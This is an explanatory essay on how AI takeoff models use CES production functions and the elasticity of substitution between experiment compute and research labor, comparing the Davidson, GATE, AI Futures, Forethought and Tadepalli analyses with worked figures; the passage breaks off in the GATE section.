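# How AI takeoff models handle substitution between compute and research labor over time

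## What the elasticity of substitution does in a takeoff model

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human ability. The shorter that period, the faster the takeoff. Forecasters study takeoff with small mathematical models, most of them borrowed from the economics of growth. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, simulates progress from the point where AI can replace a company's whole coding staff to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In some of its simulations, AI reaches superintelligence within months of making human researchers obsolete. In others, progress stalls and AI reaches superintelligence only after more hardware becomes available.

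AI research has two main inputs. Cognitive labor is the thinking, coding and experiment design done by people or AI systems. Experiment compute is the computing power used to run experiments, such as training a small model with a changed design to see whether it learns faster. Once AI systems can do research, cognitive labor could multiply very quickly, while new chips would still have to be manufactured. A modeler therefore has to estimate, for example, how much faster AI software would improve if AI supplied a million researchers tomorrow and the number of chips stayed the same.

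Researchers disagree widely about how well labor can substitute for compute in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, set out both positions. More labor might make up for missing compute, because researchers with more time can choose experiments better, design them more carefully and try ideas at small scale first. Skeptics reply that ideas eventually need testing, and that conclusive tests use a lot of compute. Takeoff models usually represent how well labor substitutes for compute with one number, the elasticity of substitution.

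### The formula

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that a cost-minimizing user chooses when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose the rental price of compute halves relative to researchers' pay. With σ = 0.5, an AI company uses 41 percent more compute per researcher, which is too little to offset the lower price, so compute's share of the budget falls. With σ = 1, the company doubles its compute per researcher and compute's share doesn't change. With σ = 2, it quadruples its compute per researcher and compute's share rises. Economists call two inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

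To get from buying decisions to the pace of research, a model needs a production formula, and nearly everyone in this debate starts from the same one. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery and their co-authors introduced it to economics, as Growiec and Muck recount in a paper on production functions. Its name is the constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

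Here K is experiment compute, L is cognitive labor and Y is the research input they produce together. The share parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on compute. The substitution parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

That relation follows from the definition of σ. In the CES formula, one more unit of compute adds α/(1 − α) × (K/L)^(ρ−1) times as much output as one more unit of labor. A company that minimizes its costs adjusts its mix until this ratio equals the price of compute divided by the price of labor. Compute per researcher is then proportional to the relative price of labor raised to the power 1/(1 − ρ), which is σ. Negative values of ρ therefore mean that compute and labor are complements (ρ = −1 gives σ = 0.5, and ρ = −0.4 gives σ = 0.71), and positive values mean that they are substitutes (ρ = 0.5 gives σ = 2).

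The formula is undefined at ρ = 0 because it contains 1/ρ, but as ρ approaches 0 it converges to the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1−α), which has σ = 1. More labor always raises output, with no upper limit, but doubling labor alone less than doubles output.

### The maximum speed

It helps to measure both inputs relative to a base date, say today, so that K = 1 and L = 1 now. The two weights add up to 1, so Y is also 1, and any later value of Y is a multiple of today's research input. Now keep K at 1 and let L grow. If ρ is negative, L^ρ is the same as 1 divided by L^|ρ|, which shrinks toward zero as labor piles up. The labor term drops out of the formula, and what remains is

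maximum speed = α^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the maximum speedup from adding research labor alone is 0.5 to the power −5, or 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) interprets this to mean that if AI research today had an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers but the same chips, software would improve at most about 30 times as fast as it does now. This interpretation is useful because very few people have a view about ρ, but a working AI researcher may well have one about what a company could do with unlimited talent and its present chips.

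The table gives the maximum speed for several values of ρ and three share parameters. It also gives the speed after a thousandfold increase in labor, which is roughly what a company with a thousand employees would get from a million AI researchers.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labor (α = 0.5) | Maximum speed, α = 0.5 | Maximum speed, α = 0.3 | Maximum speed, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
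| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 | 11 | 2.0 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | about 6 | 20 | 2.4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | about 410 | 5.9 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | about 100 | about 3,100 | 11 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | about 1,000 | about 170,000 | 35 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 32 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

With α at 0.5, the million researchers would therefore make research between 2 and 32 times as fast. A positive ρ would raise the speedup further, to about 270-fold at ρ = 0.5.

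The ceiling is extremely sensitive to ρ when ρ is near 0. Raising ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 multiplies the ceiling by 32, although σ rises only from 0.83 to 0.91. No existing estimate of σ for AI research is nearly precise enough to distinguish those two values. Whitfill and Wu, for instance, report standard errors of 0.18 and 0.34 on their two estimates.

However, a ceiling matters only if the model gets near it. With ρ = −0.1 the ceiling is about 1,000, but a thousandfold increase in labor raises the pace only to 18. Forethought argues on these grounds that any ρ between −0.2 and 0 gives similar predictions until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude. The formula supports this only for smaller increases in labor. After a tenfold increase, ρ = −0.2 gives a pace of 2.8 and Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) gives 3.2, which is close enough to ignore. After a thousandfold increase the figures are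 10 and 32, a threefold gap, and after a hundred-thousandfold increase they are 20 and 316.

Published discussions examine α far less than ρ, which looks like a mistake given the last two columns. At ρ = −0.2, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 32 to about 410, and raising it to 0.7 cuts the ceiling to about 6. Forethought assumes α = 0.5 throughout.

Although α looks like a fixed share, its value depends on the units in which the modeler measures the inputs. Cantore and Levine (2011) point out in *Getting Normalization Right* that this is true of the "share" parameters of a CES function, so nobody can calibrate or estimate them without first stating the units. For example, counting compute in single chips instead of thousands of chips changes the α needed to describe the same research process. Setting both inputs to 1 at a base date removes this dependence. α is then the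 percentage by which research input would rise, at that date, if compute rose by one percent. For a company that minimizes its costs, this equals the share of research spending that goes to compute.

This fix works for only one date. If ρ = −0.2 and α = 0.5, and labor grows tenfold while compute stays fixed, research becomes 2.8 times as fast. The most that further labor could speed it up then falls from a factor of 32 to a factor of 11.5. A modeler who wants to use this later date as the new baseline has to raise α to 0.61 to describe the same process. Changing the baseline but leaving α at 0.5 would allow a further 32-fold speedup, which the original formula rules out. This mistake is easy to make when AI systems already do a growing part of the work and last year's parameters are available.

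The formula is symmetric, so fixed labor also limits the gains from more compute, with a ceiling of (1 − α)^(1/ρ). If ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, giving today's researchers unlimited chips would speed up software progress only about sixfold.

### From one moment to a whole takeoff

The CES formula calculates the research input at a given moment from the compute and labor available at that moment. It doesn't predict what the company will discover or how much harder the next discovery will be. Takeoff models therefore add a second equation, which describes how software efficiency grows. Software efficiency, written S, is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given AI capability has fallen since a base date. If S = 10, a capability that took a thousand chips at the base date now takes a hundred. Multiplying physical compute by S gives effective compute.

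In its basic form the growth law is

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research input

where the left-hand side is the rate at which S rises. Economists have long used equations of this type for technological progress in general. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from an organization that evaluates AI systems, uses it in just this notation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the same law with one addition, an exponent on research input that allows for parallel teams duplicating each other's work. Letters vary from author to author, which can trip up a reader comparing parameters: Whitfill and Wu write φ for 1 − β, and in METR's note α is the exponent on labor, not on compute.

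The difficulty exponent β measures how fast further progress gets harder. Dividing both sides of the law by S shows that the growth rate of software efficiency equals research input divided by S^β. With β = 0.5, a fourfold improvement in S halves the growth rate for a given research input, so a company must double that input to maintain the old rate. Tadepalli attributes this to the fact that researchers can find each idea only once and have already found some of the easiest, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. METR puts β between 0.3 and 1.

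AI creates a feedback loop between the two equations. Automation compute is the computing power used to run AI researchers, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them. Whitfill and Wu model cognitive labor as the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies the available chips can run, and that number of copies rises in proportion to efficiency. At each step, S determines L, the CES formula combines L with the fixed K to give research input, and the growth law converts research input into a higher S. If this progress keeps accelerating with no added hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

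A stripped-down case shows why a model needs both equations. Let AI do all the cognitive labor, so that L rises in step with S, keep all hardware fixed, and take α = 0.5 and β = 0.5. Choose the time scale so that S initially grows at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year. The two equations then give these times:

| Assumption | Years for S to go from 1 to 100 | Years for S to go from 100 to 10,000 |
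|---|---|---|
| Labor never grows | 18 | 180 |
| ρ = −1 (σ = 0.50) | 9.9 | 90 |
| ρ = −0.5 (σ = 0.67) | 7.3 | 47 |
| ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | 5.5 | 16 |
| ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The pattern matters more than the specific years, which depend on the assumptions. Using METR's assumption that software efficiency was improving fivefold a year in January 2026 would divide every entry by about 1.6, and a different β would change them all. Using ρ = −0.2 instead of ρ = 0 adds less than a year to the first hundredfold improvement but more than triples the time for the second, because research input is by then approaching its ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find. The ceiling comes from the CES formula and the rising difficulty from the growth law, so neither equation alone would show both effects. The Cobb-Douglas row stays at 4.6 years only because, with these particular numbers, the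 gain from extra labor exactly offsets the rising difficulty.

### Short run and long run

How easily one input can replace another often depends on how long people have had to reorganize their work, which the discussion so far has left out by treating σ as a fixed property of AI research. The short-run elasticity measures how substitutable two inputs are before people have reorganized around a new mix, and the long-run elasticity measures this afterwards. *Industry Dynamics and the Minimum Wage* (Aaronson, French and colleagues, 2016) compared fast-food restaurants on either side of US state borders where only one state had raised its minimum wage. After the increase, restaurants that stayed open kept about the same number of workers, but more restaurants closed and more new ones opened. The paper's explanation is that owners can choose freely between equipment and staff when planning a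 restaurant but are stuck with that mix once it is built, so the industry adjusts only as new, more heavily equipped restaurants replace old ones. In this example, the short-run elasticity is close to zero and the long-run elasticity is clearly higher.

In *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, Jones (2003) describes how techniques, like buildings and machines, can tie a producer to one mix of inputs. A technique works much less well with a mix other than the one people developed it for, so substitution is hard in the short run. Given time, people can discover techniques that suit a new mix, and the long-run elasticity depends on how easy those discoveries are.

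If a company gained a million AI researchers tomorrow, it would start with research methods developed for a staff of a thousand. σ might appear low for the first few months, even if the company later learned to get far more out of each experiment. The CES formula cannot represent that change because its σ is fixed.

### What the modeler has to choose

A modeler has to define K and L before using any of these equations to make a forecast. K might be all the computing power used for experiments, or it might be the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Whitfill and Wu tried both definitions with the same data from four AI companies, and found that compute and labor were substitutes under one and complements under the other. The σ in different models may also refer to different pairs of inputs. Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 describes how well some research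 tasks make up for others, and the compute in that model runs AI researchers rather than experiments, so it would be an error to put 0.61 into the formula above.

The value of ρ has to be given together with α, because neither alone determines the maximum speed. A rough value of ρ is enough if labor grows only tenfold during the period of interest, but if labor grows a millionfold, small differences in ρ dominate the result.

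Most models assume by default that the elasticity of substitution stays the same throughout the takeoff. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its model leaves out a change that might speed up takeoff, in which companies with vast amounts of labor shift toward research that depends less on compute. A modeler who wants to include this shift needs a rough estimate of how long it takes compared with the takeoff. The short-run elasticity applies for nearly all of the takeoff if reorganizing research takes years and the takeoff takes months. It hardly matters if AI researchers can reorganize their own work in days or weeks, as Forethought suggests they might.

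## Deciding what counts as compute and what counts as labor

An AI company can substitute in two ways during a takeoff. It can replace human researchers with AI systems, which run on automation compute, or it can use more cognitive labor, from people or AI, to get by with less experiment compute. The elasticity in the CES formula measures only how well cognitive labor and experiment compute substitute for each other. Replacing people with AI happens inside L, the cognitive labor term, and companies have already begun to do it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

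Some models use a single parameter for how easily AI can replace researchers and how easily extra thought can replace measurements. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (not the Jones who wrote about short-run and long-run substitution), treats research as a set of tasks. Progress depends on the share of tasks machines can do, how productive machines are at them, and how much the weakest tasks hold back the rest. "Machines" includes microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, so the same bottleneck parameter applies to both kinds of substitution. The model also assumes that people can do every task a machine can, which is reasonable for writing code but not for training a neural network, which nobody can do by hand.

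### How automation can rise while ρ stays fixed

Tadepalli models the replacement of people in detail and leaves experiments out. Research again consists of many tasks, and AI can do some share of them. A one percent rise in the level of AI technology raises efficiency, meaning output per unit of compute on automated tasks, by η percent. It also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. The tasks are complements, with σ = 0.61 (ρ = −0.64), a value taken from a model of automation across the economy.

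Because the tasks are complements, the remaining human tasks limit what AI labor can achieve. If AI can do half the tasks and has unlimited computing power for them, the human staff all work on the other half, and total research capacity rises to 5.9 times what the staff managed alone. This limit is (1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ)), where a is the automated share. (Tadepalli writes α for this share, which is unrelated to the α in the CES formula.) At 90 percent automation the limit is about 370 times, and at 99 percent about 134,000 times.

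Automating more tasks raises the limit but doesn't add any AI workers. It spreads the same chips over more tasks. Once they are spread thinly enough, people go back to working on automated tasks too, and research capacity is just the sum of human and AI labor. A software intelligence explosion in this model therefore needs both kinds of improvement to be fast enough:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

where β is the difficulty exponent and λ, at most 1, discounts research effort for duplicated work.

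Tadepalli's central estimates narrowly meet the efficiency condition, since each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and acceleration requires more than 2. They easily meet the automation condition, since the same doubling raises the limit set by human-only tasks about 11-fold. When Tadepalli varied the uncertain inputs in a simulation, 49 percent of the runs produced an explosion, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability.

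In that simulation, σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, not between labor and experiments, and nobody has estimated it for AI research. Learning its exact value would remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, but this doesn't show that substitution between compute and labor hardly matters.

The two kinds of substitution can be combined by using Tadepalli's research capacity as L in the CES formula. The table assumes α = 0.5, fixed experiment compute, and AI labor equal to a thousand times the human staff.

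| Share of tasks AI can do | Cognitive labor (L) | Research pace, ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | Research pace, ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 207 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| 99% | 960 | 4.8 | 10 |

Increasing automation from 50 to 90 percent multiplies cognitive labor by 36 but, at ρ = −0.4, only doubles the pace of research. Because ρ stays constant, a rise in the share of a company's research done by AI is not evidence that cognitive labor has become a better substitute for experiments.

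Automated labor and experiments compete for the same chips, but automated labor probably uses only a small share. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, predict how fast AI would improve once it can replace human coders. They define that starting point so that 5 percent of a company's compute can run 30 times as many AI coders as the company has human researchers. If that is roughly right, running the AI workforce leaves experiment compute almost unchanged.

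### Three ways to measure compute

METR (2026), in a note on the economics of AI improving itself, lists training compute, the compute that runs AI systems, and experiments as separate possible bottlenecks. A modeler who excludes the compute that runs AI researchers can still define K as all research chips, as near-frontier experiments (those close in size to the largest training run), or as the number of experiments the chips can run on models of a fixed capability.

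An invented example shows how much this matters for estimates. Suppose the price of chips falls tenfold relative to researchers' pay, and a company ends up with 100 times as many research chips per researcher. Over the same period, software becomes 10 times as efficient, and the largest training run grows to use 1,000 times as many chips. The apparent σ is the change in K per researcher divided by the change in K's relative price, with both changes measured in factors of ten.

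| What K counts | K per researcher | Relative price of one unit | Apparent σ | Effect on K if software efficiency doubles and chips stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100 times as many | Falls 10-fold | 2 | None |
| Experiments at fixed capability | 1,000 times as many | Falls 100-fold | 1.5 | Doubles |
| Near-frontier experiments | One tenth as many | Rises 100-fold | 0.5 | None |

The same purchases can make compute and labor look like substitutes or complements, depending on what counts as each. Whitfill and Wu found both results in real data.

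Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's paper on compute bottlenecks that researchers need compute only because it lets them run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, and can also run twice as many AI researchers. Experiments and research labor therefore both grow during a takeoff, but the case for a bottleneck depends on one of them being fixed.

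If this is right, K and L both grow in proportion to software efficiency S, so research input does too, whatever the value of ρ. In the simple case from the previous section (α = 0.5, β = 0.5), the definition of K matters more than ρ. When K grows with S, S goes from 1 to 100 in 1.8 years and from 100 to 10,000 in about two months. With K fixed, those steps took 9.9 and 90 years at ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5), and 4.6 years each under Cobb-Douglas.

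Some evidence suggests that software gains reduce the compute experiments need. According to figures Tadepalli collects, the compute needed to run AI at a given test score has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, and the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance has fallen about 2.7-fold a year. The compute needed for AI labor and for training experiments has thus fallen at similar rates.

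Most of the measured gains depend on scale, however. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 from changes that help at any size. Someone training very small models might therefore have been able to run only two or three times as many experiments on the same chips in 2023 as in 2012. Small experiments may also mislead, because a change that helps mainly in large models can look worthless in a small one.

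The argument still holds, though, if the number of experiments grows only with the square root of S, so that a hundredfold software gain yields ten times as many. At ρ = −1, the two steps then take 3.2 and 2.4 years, which is slower than under full proportionality but much faster than 9.9 and 90 years.

**Do only near-frontier experiments count?** Forethought considers the reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, for example experiments that use 1 percent of a company's compute. With fixed hardware, a company can run only so many of these. Whitfill and Wu write their number as

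E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

where x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of the full scale gives accurate results, x is 1,000. Better software leaves E unchanged because it stretches research compute and training compute equally. A large x doesn't remove the bottleneck either, as long as it is constant. For E to grow on fixed hardware through better extrapolation, researchers would have to keep learning to draw the same conclusions from ever smaller tests.

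E can also grow if a company chooses to shrink its largest training run. After software efficiency doubles, a company could train an equally capable model with half the compute. Whitfill and Wu assume, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that companies use one unit of compute for research for every three they use for training. A company with that split could halve its training run and give the freed compute to research. Research compute would rise from 1 unit to 2.5 while the training run shrank from 3 units to 1.5, so the company could run five times as many full-size experiments. However, this would delay the training of a more capable model.

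Forethought disputes the skeptic's claim that near-frontier experiments are a bottleneck on algorithmic progress. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were a true bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought says it didn't.

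Forethought gives no figures for the decline, and the world total may be the wrong measure. A company that multiplies its training and research budgets by 100 can still run as many near-frontier experiments as before, regardless of what other companies do. Whitfill and Wu can't settle this with their data because they apply the 1:3 ratio to every company in every year, which assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stays constant.

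But the argument has force even if E stayed flat. If the compute needed to train to a given performance halves every 8.4 months, as one of Tadepalli's sources estimates, software efficiency rises about 20,000-fold in ten years. With β = 0.3, the low end of METR's range, research input must grow about twentyfold to keep up that pace. But with E flat, ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) and α = 0.5 at the start, no amount of extra labor could have raised research input more than 5.7-fold.

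A skeptic could answer this evidence in two ways. Labor may have been the scarcer input a decade ago, which would mean a lower α, but α would have to be below about 0.3 to explain the evidence. Or much of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs rather than more research, as Gundlach's results suggest. On balance, the past decade counts against the view that only near-frontier experiments matter and that labor is a poor substitute for them. It doesn't show that the compute needed per experiment falls in proportion to software progress. A modeler could let K grow in proportion to S raised to some power between 0 and 1 and report how the forecast changes with that power.

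### What counts as more labor

The simplest measure of labor is headcount. Whitfill and Wu use it, and their figures include product and operations staff. Headcount treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli notes that, as a result, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research in the standard growth model than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

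AI workers can become faster and more skilled as well as more numerous. As Forethought points out, economic estimates of ρ mostly reflect what happens when firms add workers, so they are weak evidence about the effect of making workers smarter or faster. Forethought expects those gains to be bottlenecked less.

Kokotajlo and Lifland make separate guesses for speed, numbers and skill, with compute held fixed:

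- If everyone at an AI company worked 30 times as fast, they would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own working time. From small informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that such a cut would reduce progress per working hour to 22 percent of today's. Thirty times 0.22 gives a speedup of about 7.
- Having 30 times as many of these fast workers would speed research up by a further factor of 3, with a 90 percent range of 1.5 to 6.
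- Making everyone as good as the best researcher would add a factor of 2.5.

They then apply a penalty because copies of one AI system may share blind spots, and arrive at an overall speedup of 26.

A modeler who measured labor in hours of work would get a different elasticity from each stage of this calculation. With α = 0.5, speed alone gives 30 times the labor and 7 times the research, which implies σ ≈ 1.2 (ρ ≈ 0.17). Adding the extra workers gives 900 times the labor and 21 times the research, so σ falls to about 0.94 (ρ ≈ −0.06). Adding skill leaves the hours unchanged but raises the pace of research to about 52 times the baseline, so σ rises to 1.1 (ρ ≈ 0.1). These are rough guesses, so the exact values mean little, but the apparent elasticity crosses 1 twice without any change in the underlying views.

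The factor of 2.5 for skill comes from a survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland ran between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked eight friends, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25, higher than Kokotajlo and Lifland's own earlier guess of 4. The median for research taste alone, meaning skill at choosing, designing and learning from experiments, was 3.25. Because companies already employ a mix of people, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that moving from today's staff to all top staff would capture about half the gain, or a factor of 2.5.

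Forethought cites the survey as a reason to raise ρ. But the respondents were eight friends, a very small and unrepresentative sample, guessing about a hypothetical company. Their answers also don't extend to AI systems more skilled than any human. Even a bigger sample wouldn't pin down ρ, because the survey didn't measure how much more labor a top researcher supplies. It supports a higher ρ only if the modeler measures labor by headcount. A 2.5-fold speedup fits ρ = −0.4 if top staff supply 11 times as much effective labor as today's staff, and it fits Cobb-Douglas if they supply 6 times as much.

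A modeler can also treat research taste as a multiplier on compute (K), since a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured taste this way on eight AI research tasks. The AI model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out on one GPU for up to 40 hours. The study compared each model with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human attempts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), and this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025 for leading models.

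The compute budget didn't include the model's own thinking, so the test comes close to measuring how much experiment compute cognitive labor can save. But the scale is tiny, and the tasks were chosen for quick feedback. Progress also looks slower when measured by the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts', which has doubled only every 14.6 months.

Taste can raise the maximum speed if it multiplies compute (K) in the formula, but not if it multiplies labor (L). With unlimited labor, research input equals K × α^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, a taste multiplier of 2.3 on K raises the maximum from 5.7 to 13, while the same improvement applied to L leaves it at 5.7.

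A thousand copies of a researcher working in parallel will duplicate some of each other's work. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, as does Tadepalli, with an exponent on the whole research input, which discounts extra experiments as heavily as extra people. Running experiments in parallel also has limits. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round, whereas a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results.

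If duplication affects labor alone, ignoring it can make labor look like a poor substitute for compute. Suppose the true process is Cobb-Douglas with α = 0.5, but a thousand copies do only as much useful work as 32 researchers (an exponent of 0.5 on labor). Research then speeds up 5.6-fold. A modeler who counted the copies as a thousand full researchers would infer ρ ≈ −0.35 (σ ≈ 0.74) and a maximum speedup of about 7-fold. The true process has no maximum, and a million copies would speed research up 32-fold.

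The labor estimate also depends on how modelers measure AI's help. In a survey on AI use, METR (2026) separates how much faster people finish tasks from how much more valuable their work becomes. METR expects speed to overstate value, partly because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. If so, modelers who enter the speed gain as L will overstate labor relative to the progress it produces.

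The table gives the direction in which each choice pushes the apparent elasticity, for the same underlying research process.

| Choice | Apparent σ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| K includes automation compute | Higher | AI replacing staff looks like compute replacing labor |
| K is chips | Higher | Companies bought many more chips as chips got cheaper |
| K is experiments at fixed capability | Closer to 1 | Software gains raise the number of experiments and cut their price by the same factor |
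| K is near-frontier experiments | Lower | Each experiment costs more as training runs grow |
| L is headcount or hours, while skill rises | Higher | Research speeds up with no measured increase in labor |
| L includes skill | Lower | The same speedup corresponds to more labor |
| L ignores duplicated work | Lower | Many extra workers add little |
| L is speed on tasks | Lower | The labor gain is overstated |

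## Models that fix the elasticity below one

Three published takeoff models contain a CES formula with σ fixed below 1: Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (*Takeoff speeds report*, 2023), Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) and the AI Futures Model. Each applies the formula to different inputs, so their values of ρ refer to different quantities. Only the AI Futures Model has a ρ specifically for labor and experiment compute, and it covers only coding labor.

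| Model | What the CES formula combines | ρ (σ) | What limits software research when AI labor is plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Tasks in producing goods, in hardware research and in software research | Separate values for goods and research, with a weaker bottleneck in research | Tasks AI can't do, including running experiments |
| GATE | Labor tasks across the whole economy | −0.65 (0.61) | Research spending |
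| AI Futures Model, first CES formula | Coding tasks | −2 (0.33) | Coding tasks AI can't do yet |
| AI Futures Model, second CES formula | Coding labor and experiment compute | −0.155 (0.87) | Experiment compute |

### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson asks in the abstract of his Open Philanthropy report how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that adapting the work to AI would be profitable and that organizations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. Tasks that would take longer to reorganize don't count as automatable yet, so the definition of automation, rather than ρ, accounts for some of the delay that separates the short run from the long run.

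The model has three CES functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each takes capital, labor, effective compute, a level of automation and a general productivity term. The goods function gives the economy's output, part of which goes into more equipment and chips. The two research functions give the improvements in chips and algorithms. Together, these results determine how large a training run can be, and therefore how many tasks AI can do in the next time step.

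Within each function, output depends on many complementary tasks, as in Tadepalli's model, so the tasks AI can't take over limit the total. Only people can do some of these tasks, and others need equipment, as Davidson says of experiments.

The two-input formula for maximum speed, α^(1/ρ), also holds if equipment does a fixed share α of the research tasks, cognitive labor does the rest, and output on every task starts at 1. Forethought likewise suggests thinking of α as a fraction of tasks.

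Davidson calculates in the *Takeoff speeds report* that unlimited cognitive labor would raise GDP only about fourfold if capital and technology stayed fixed. His example is building a house, which takes physical inputs that cognitive labor can't replace. Going from 100 billion to a trillion human-level AI systems might therefore raise GDP by much less than a factor of 2, so he mainly tracks what AI can do instead of what it adds to GDP.

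Working out ρ from the limit requires knowing α. A limit of 4 corresponds to ρ = −0.5 (σ = 0.67) if α is 0.5, to ρ = −0.87 (σ = 0.54) if α is 0.3, and to ρ = −0.26 (σ = 0.80) if α is 0.7.

Davidson chose values that let physical equipment hold back GDP much more than it holds back research. He bases this on a thought experiment in which engineers upload the smartest human minds and run billions of them at a hundred times normal speed. He thinks research would go a lot faster, but that the same minds could do far less to provide people with goods and services using existing technology.

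The argument is a good reason to give research a higher ceiling than output, but it doesn't establish how much higher. If α is 0.5, capping the research speedup at tenfold implies ρ = −0.30 (σ = 0.77), and capping it at a hundredfold implies ρ = −0.15 (σ = 0.87). The thought experiment also covers research in general, including fields such as mathematics that need little equipment, whereas faster AI researchers would have less compute for experiments for each hour of their own work.

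Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a playground where users can enter their own parameter values. The model's research functions include capital and effective compute as well as labor, so a ρ taken from it may not describe the trade-off between cognitive labor and experiment compute alone.

Workers in the model also move to new tasks instantly. When AI automates 20 percent of tasks, the people who did them switch to the remaining 80 percent. Davidson accepts that this is unrealistic and that modeling a delay would slow takeoff. He expects the delay to matter more in the wider economy than in AI research, because AI might automate the whole trucking industry but is less likely to fully automate a particular job within AI research.

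With Davidson's parameter ranges, the simulations gave a median takeoff of 3.6 years from 20 to 100 percent automation, and a median date of 2045 for AI that can do all cognitive work. The AI Futures Project reports that compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected, and that newer data moves the model's median date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. It also points out that neither Davidson nor GATE's developers claim that their models are meant to accurately describe the second half of a takeoff, from full automation of AI research to AI far beyond human ability.

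### GATE

GATE simulates how investment in AI affects the world economy and how the resulting growth funds more investment. An imagined planner decides each year how much of the world's output to consume and how much to spend on chips, other capital, hardware research and software research. Epoch AI presents the results as forecasts conditional on the chosen assumptions, not as its own predictions, and considers the general patterns more reliable than the exact numbers.

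Compute and labor don't enter research separately in this model. In *GATE*, the growth rate of software efficiency is

(dS/dt)/S = θ × S^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

where θ is a constant, φ does the job of the difficulty exponent β, and λ sets how much extra spending helps. The planner divides effective compute between training AI systems and running them on tasks in the economy. No compute goes to experiments. Epoch AI chose total spending as the input in order to avoid tracking human and AI labor, and suggests lowering λ to represent a view in which human researchers are a bottleneck.

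The AI Futures Project describes both GATE and the Full Takeoff Model as models in which experiment compute, automation compute and the share of automated tasks determine the input to AI research. GATE's published equations don't fit this description, because under them a company with plenty of money can always run as many experiments as it needs.

The default λ is 0.14, so a tenfold increase in spending makes software progress 1.4 times as fast and a thousandfold increase makes it 2.6 times as fast. There is no maximum speed, but the returns fall off so quickly that spending would have to rise about 250,000-fold to speed up research 5.7 times, which is the ceiling in the CES formula at ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5. (GATE does put a ceiling on software efficiency itself. It limits how good algorithms can eventually become, and slows progress as they approach that point.)

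Epoch AI calculated λ = 0.14 by multiplying 0.4, an estimate of the returns to human labor in improving the chess program Stockfish, by 0.35, a figure for how much research labor responds to extra money. The calculation doesn't involve compute, so this value of λ isn't evidence about substitution between compute and labor. One table in *GATE* lists the default as 0.0625, but the written explanation and the calibration that depends on it both use 0.14.

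GATE's complementarity parameter is in a different part of the model. The total labor input T, which combines with capital to produce the world's output, is a CES function of all labor tasks:

T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

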